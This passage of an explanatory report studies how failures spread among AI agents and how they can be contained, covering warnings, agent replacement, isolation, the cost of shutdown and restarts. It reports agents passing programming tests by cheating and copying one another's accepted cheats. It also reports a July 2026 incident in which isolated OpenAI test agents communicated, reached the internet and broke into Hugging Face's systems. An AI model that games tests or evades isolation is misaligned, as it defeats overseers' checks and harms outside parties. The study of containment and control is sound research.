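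Early warnings worked better. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours but no verdicts, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

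Replacing agents also seems to help. Given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting with new agents and a clean record may therefore be safer after such a failure than correcting the old agents.

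Cheating did not always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, so mixing models might slow the spread. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on a second problem. The percentages are a poor guide to other kinds of work, because all the tasks were programming problems that could only be passed by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

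Separating groups of agents could contain a failure that warnings can no longer stop. If each failing agent makes 1.5 others fail on average, failures keep spreading. If separation halves that number to 0.75, one initial failure leads to an average of about four in total, including the first. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents can also influence one another through ordinary messages, so cutting only their technical connections may not be enough.

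An incident in July 2026 shows how separation between agents can fail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect itself without waiting for a regulator, but nobody could have halted the agents at their source without first finding it.

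### Are agents easier to stop than people?

Failures among AI agents are in some ways easier to contain than bank runs. A government can't pause every worried depositor, but a company that hosts a model can pause all the agents using it. A shared model lets a fault spread widely, but it also lets the company correct the model once and return the corrected version to everyone. Software can also hold an agent to a promise from the moment the agent makes it, as in FRAIL.

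These advantages depend on someone being able to reach the agents. FRAIL's software controlled every account, but real agents belong to different owners and use different services. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents work across organizations, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can reach. Downloaded copies of a model, which its developer can't switch off, are useful if only the developer's servers have failed but dangerous if the model itself is faulty.

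A government whose firms depend on a foreign AI provider may also be unable to make that provider stop a service or keep one running. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 affected users abroad because the company was American.

Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and social harms mostly continued because nobody had clear authority to intervene. Physical harms and harms involving AI agents mostly continued because nobody had the technical ability to stop the system, although more autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, since a system that someone stops before it does harm may never be recorded. Many of the incidents also involved deepfakes or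 fraud rather than groups of agents.

### The cost of switching off agents that people depend on

Stock exchanges can pause trading for 15 minutes with little harm to most people. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that AI systems can't be turned off in the same way, because other systems depend on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents.

Whether to halt a faulty model depends partly on what can replace it. Suppose agents handle 10,000 payments an hour for many firms, and a fault makes 1% of the payments go wrong. Each mistake costs €500, and delaying a payment costs €20.

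| Choice | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty agents running | €50,000 |
| Halt them with no substitute | €200,000 |
| Halt them, with a substitute for 80% of payments | €40,000 |

If nothing can replace the agents, halting them costs four times as much as leaving them running. Halting them becomes cheaper once staff or another model can handle more than 75% of the payments. It would also be cheaper without a substitute if the fault spread until more than 4% of payments went wrong, but officials would have to recognize the danger before most of the damage was done.

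The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is weak evidence about this cost. Fable 5, the public one, had been available for only three days, so few firms can have relied on it heavily, and Anthropic argued that other public models had similar abilities. The episode is better evidence about restarting, because Anthropic could switch the models off within hours but took almost three weeks to restore them fully. Perez reports that it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the security bypass that had worried officials.

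A restart after a failure among many companies' agents would be harder. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists two of the necessary steps as open research problems: returning agents to an earlier safe state and keeping them working at a reduced level. The rules don't help much either. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained when a halted system may start again.
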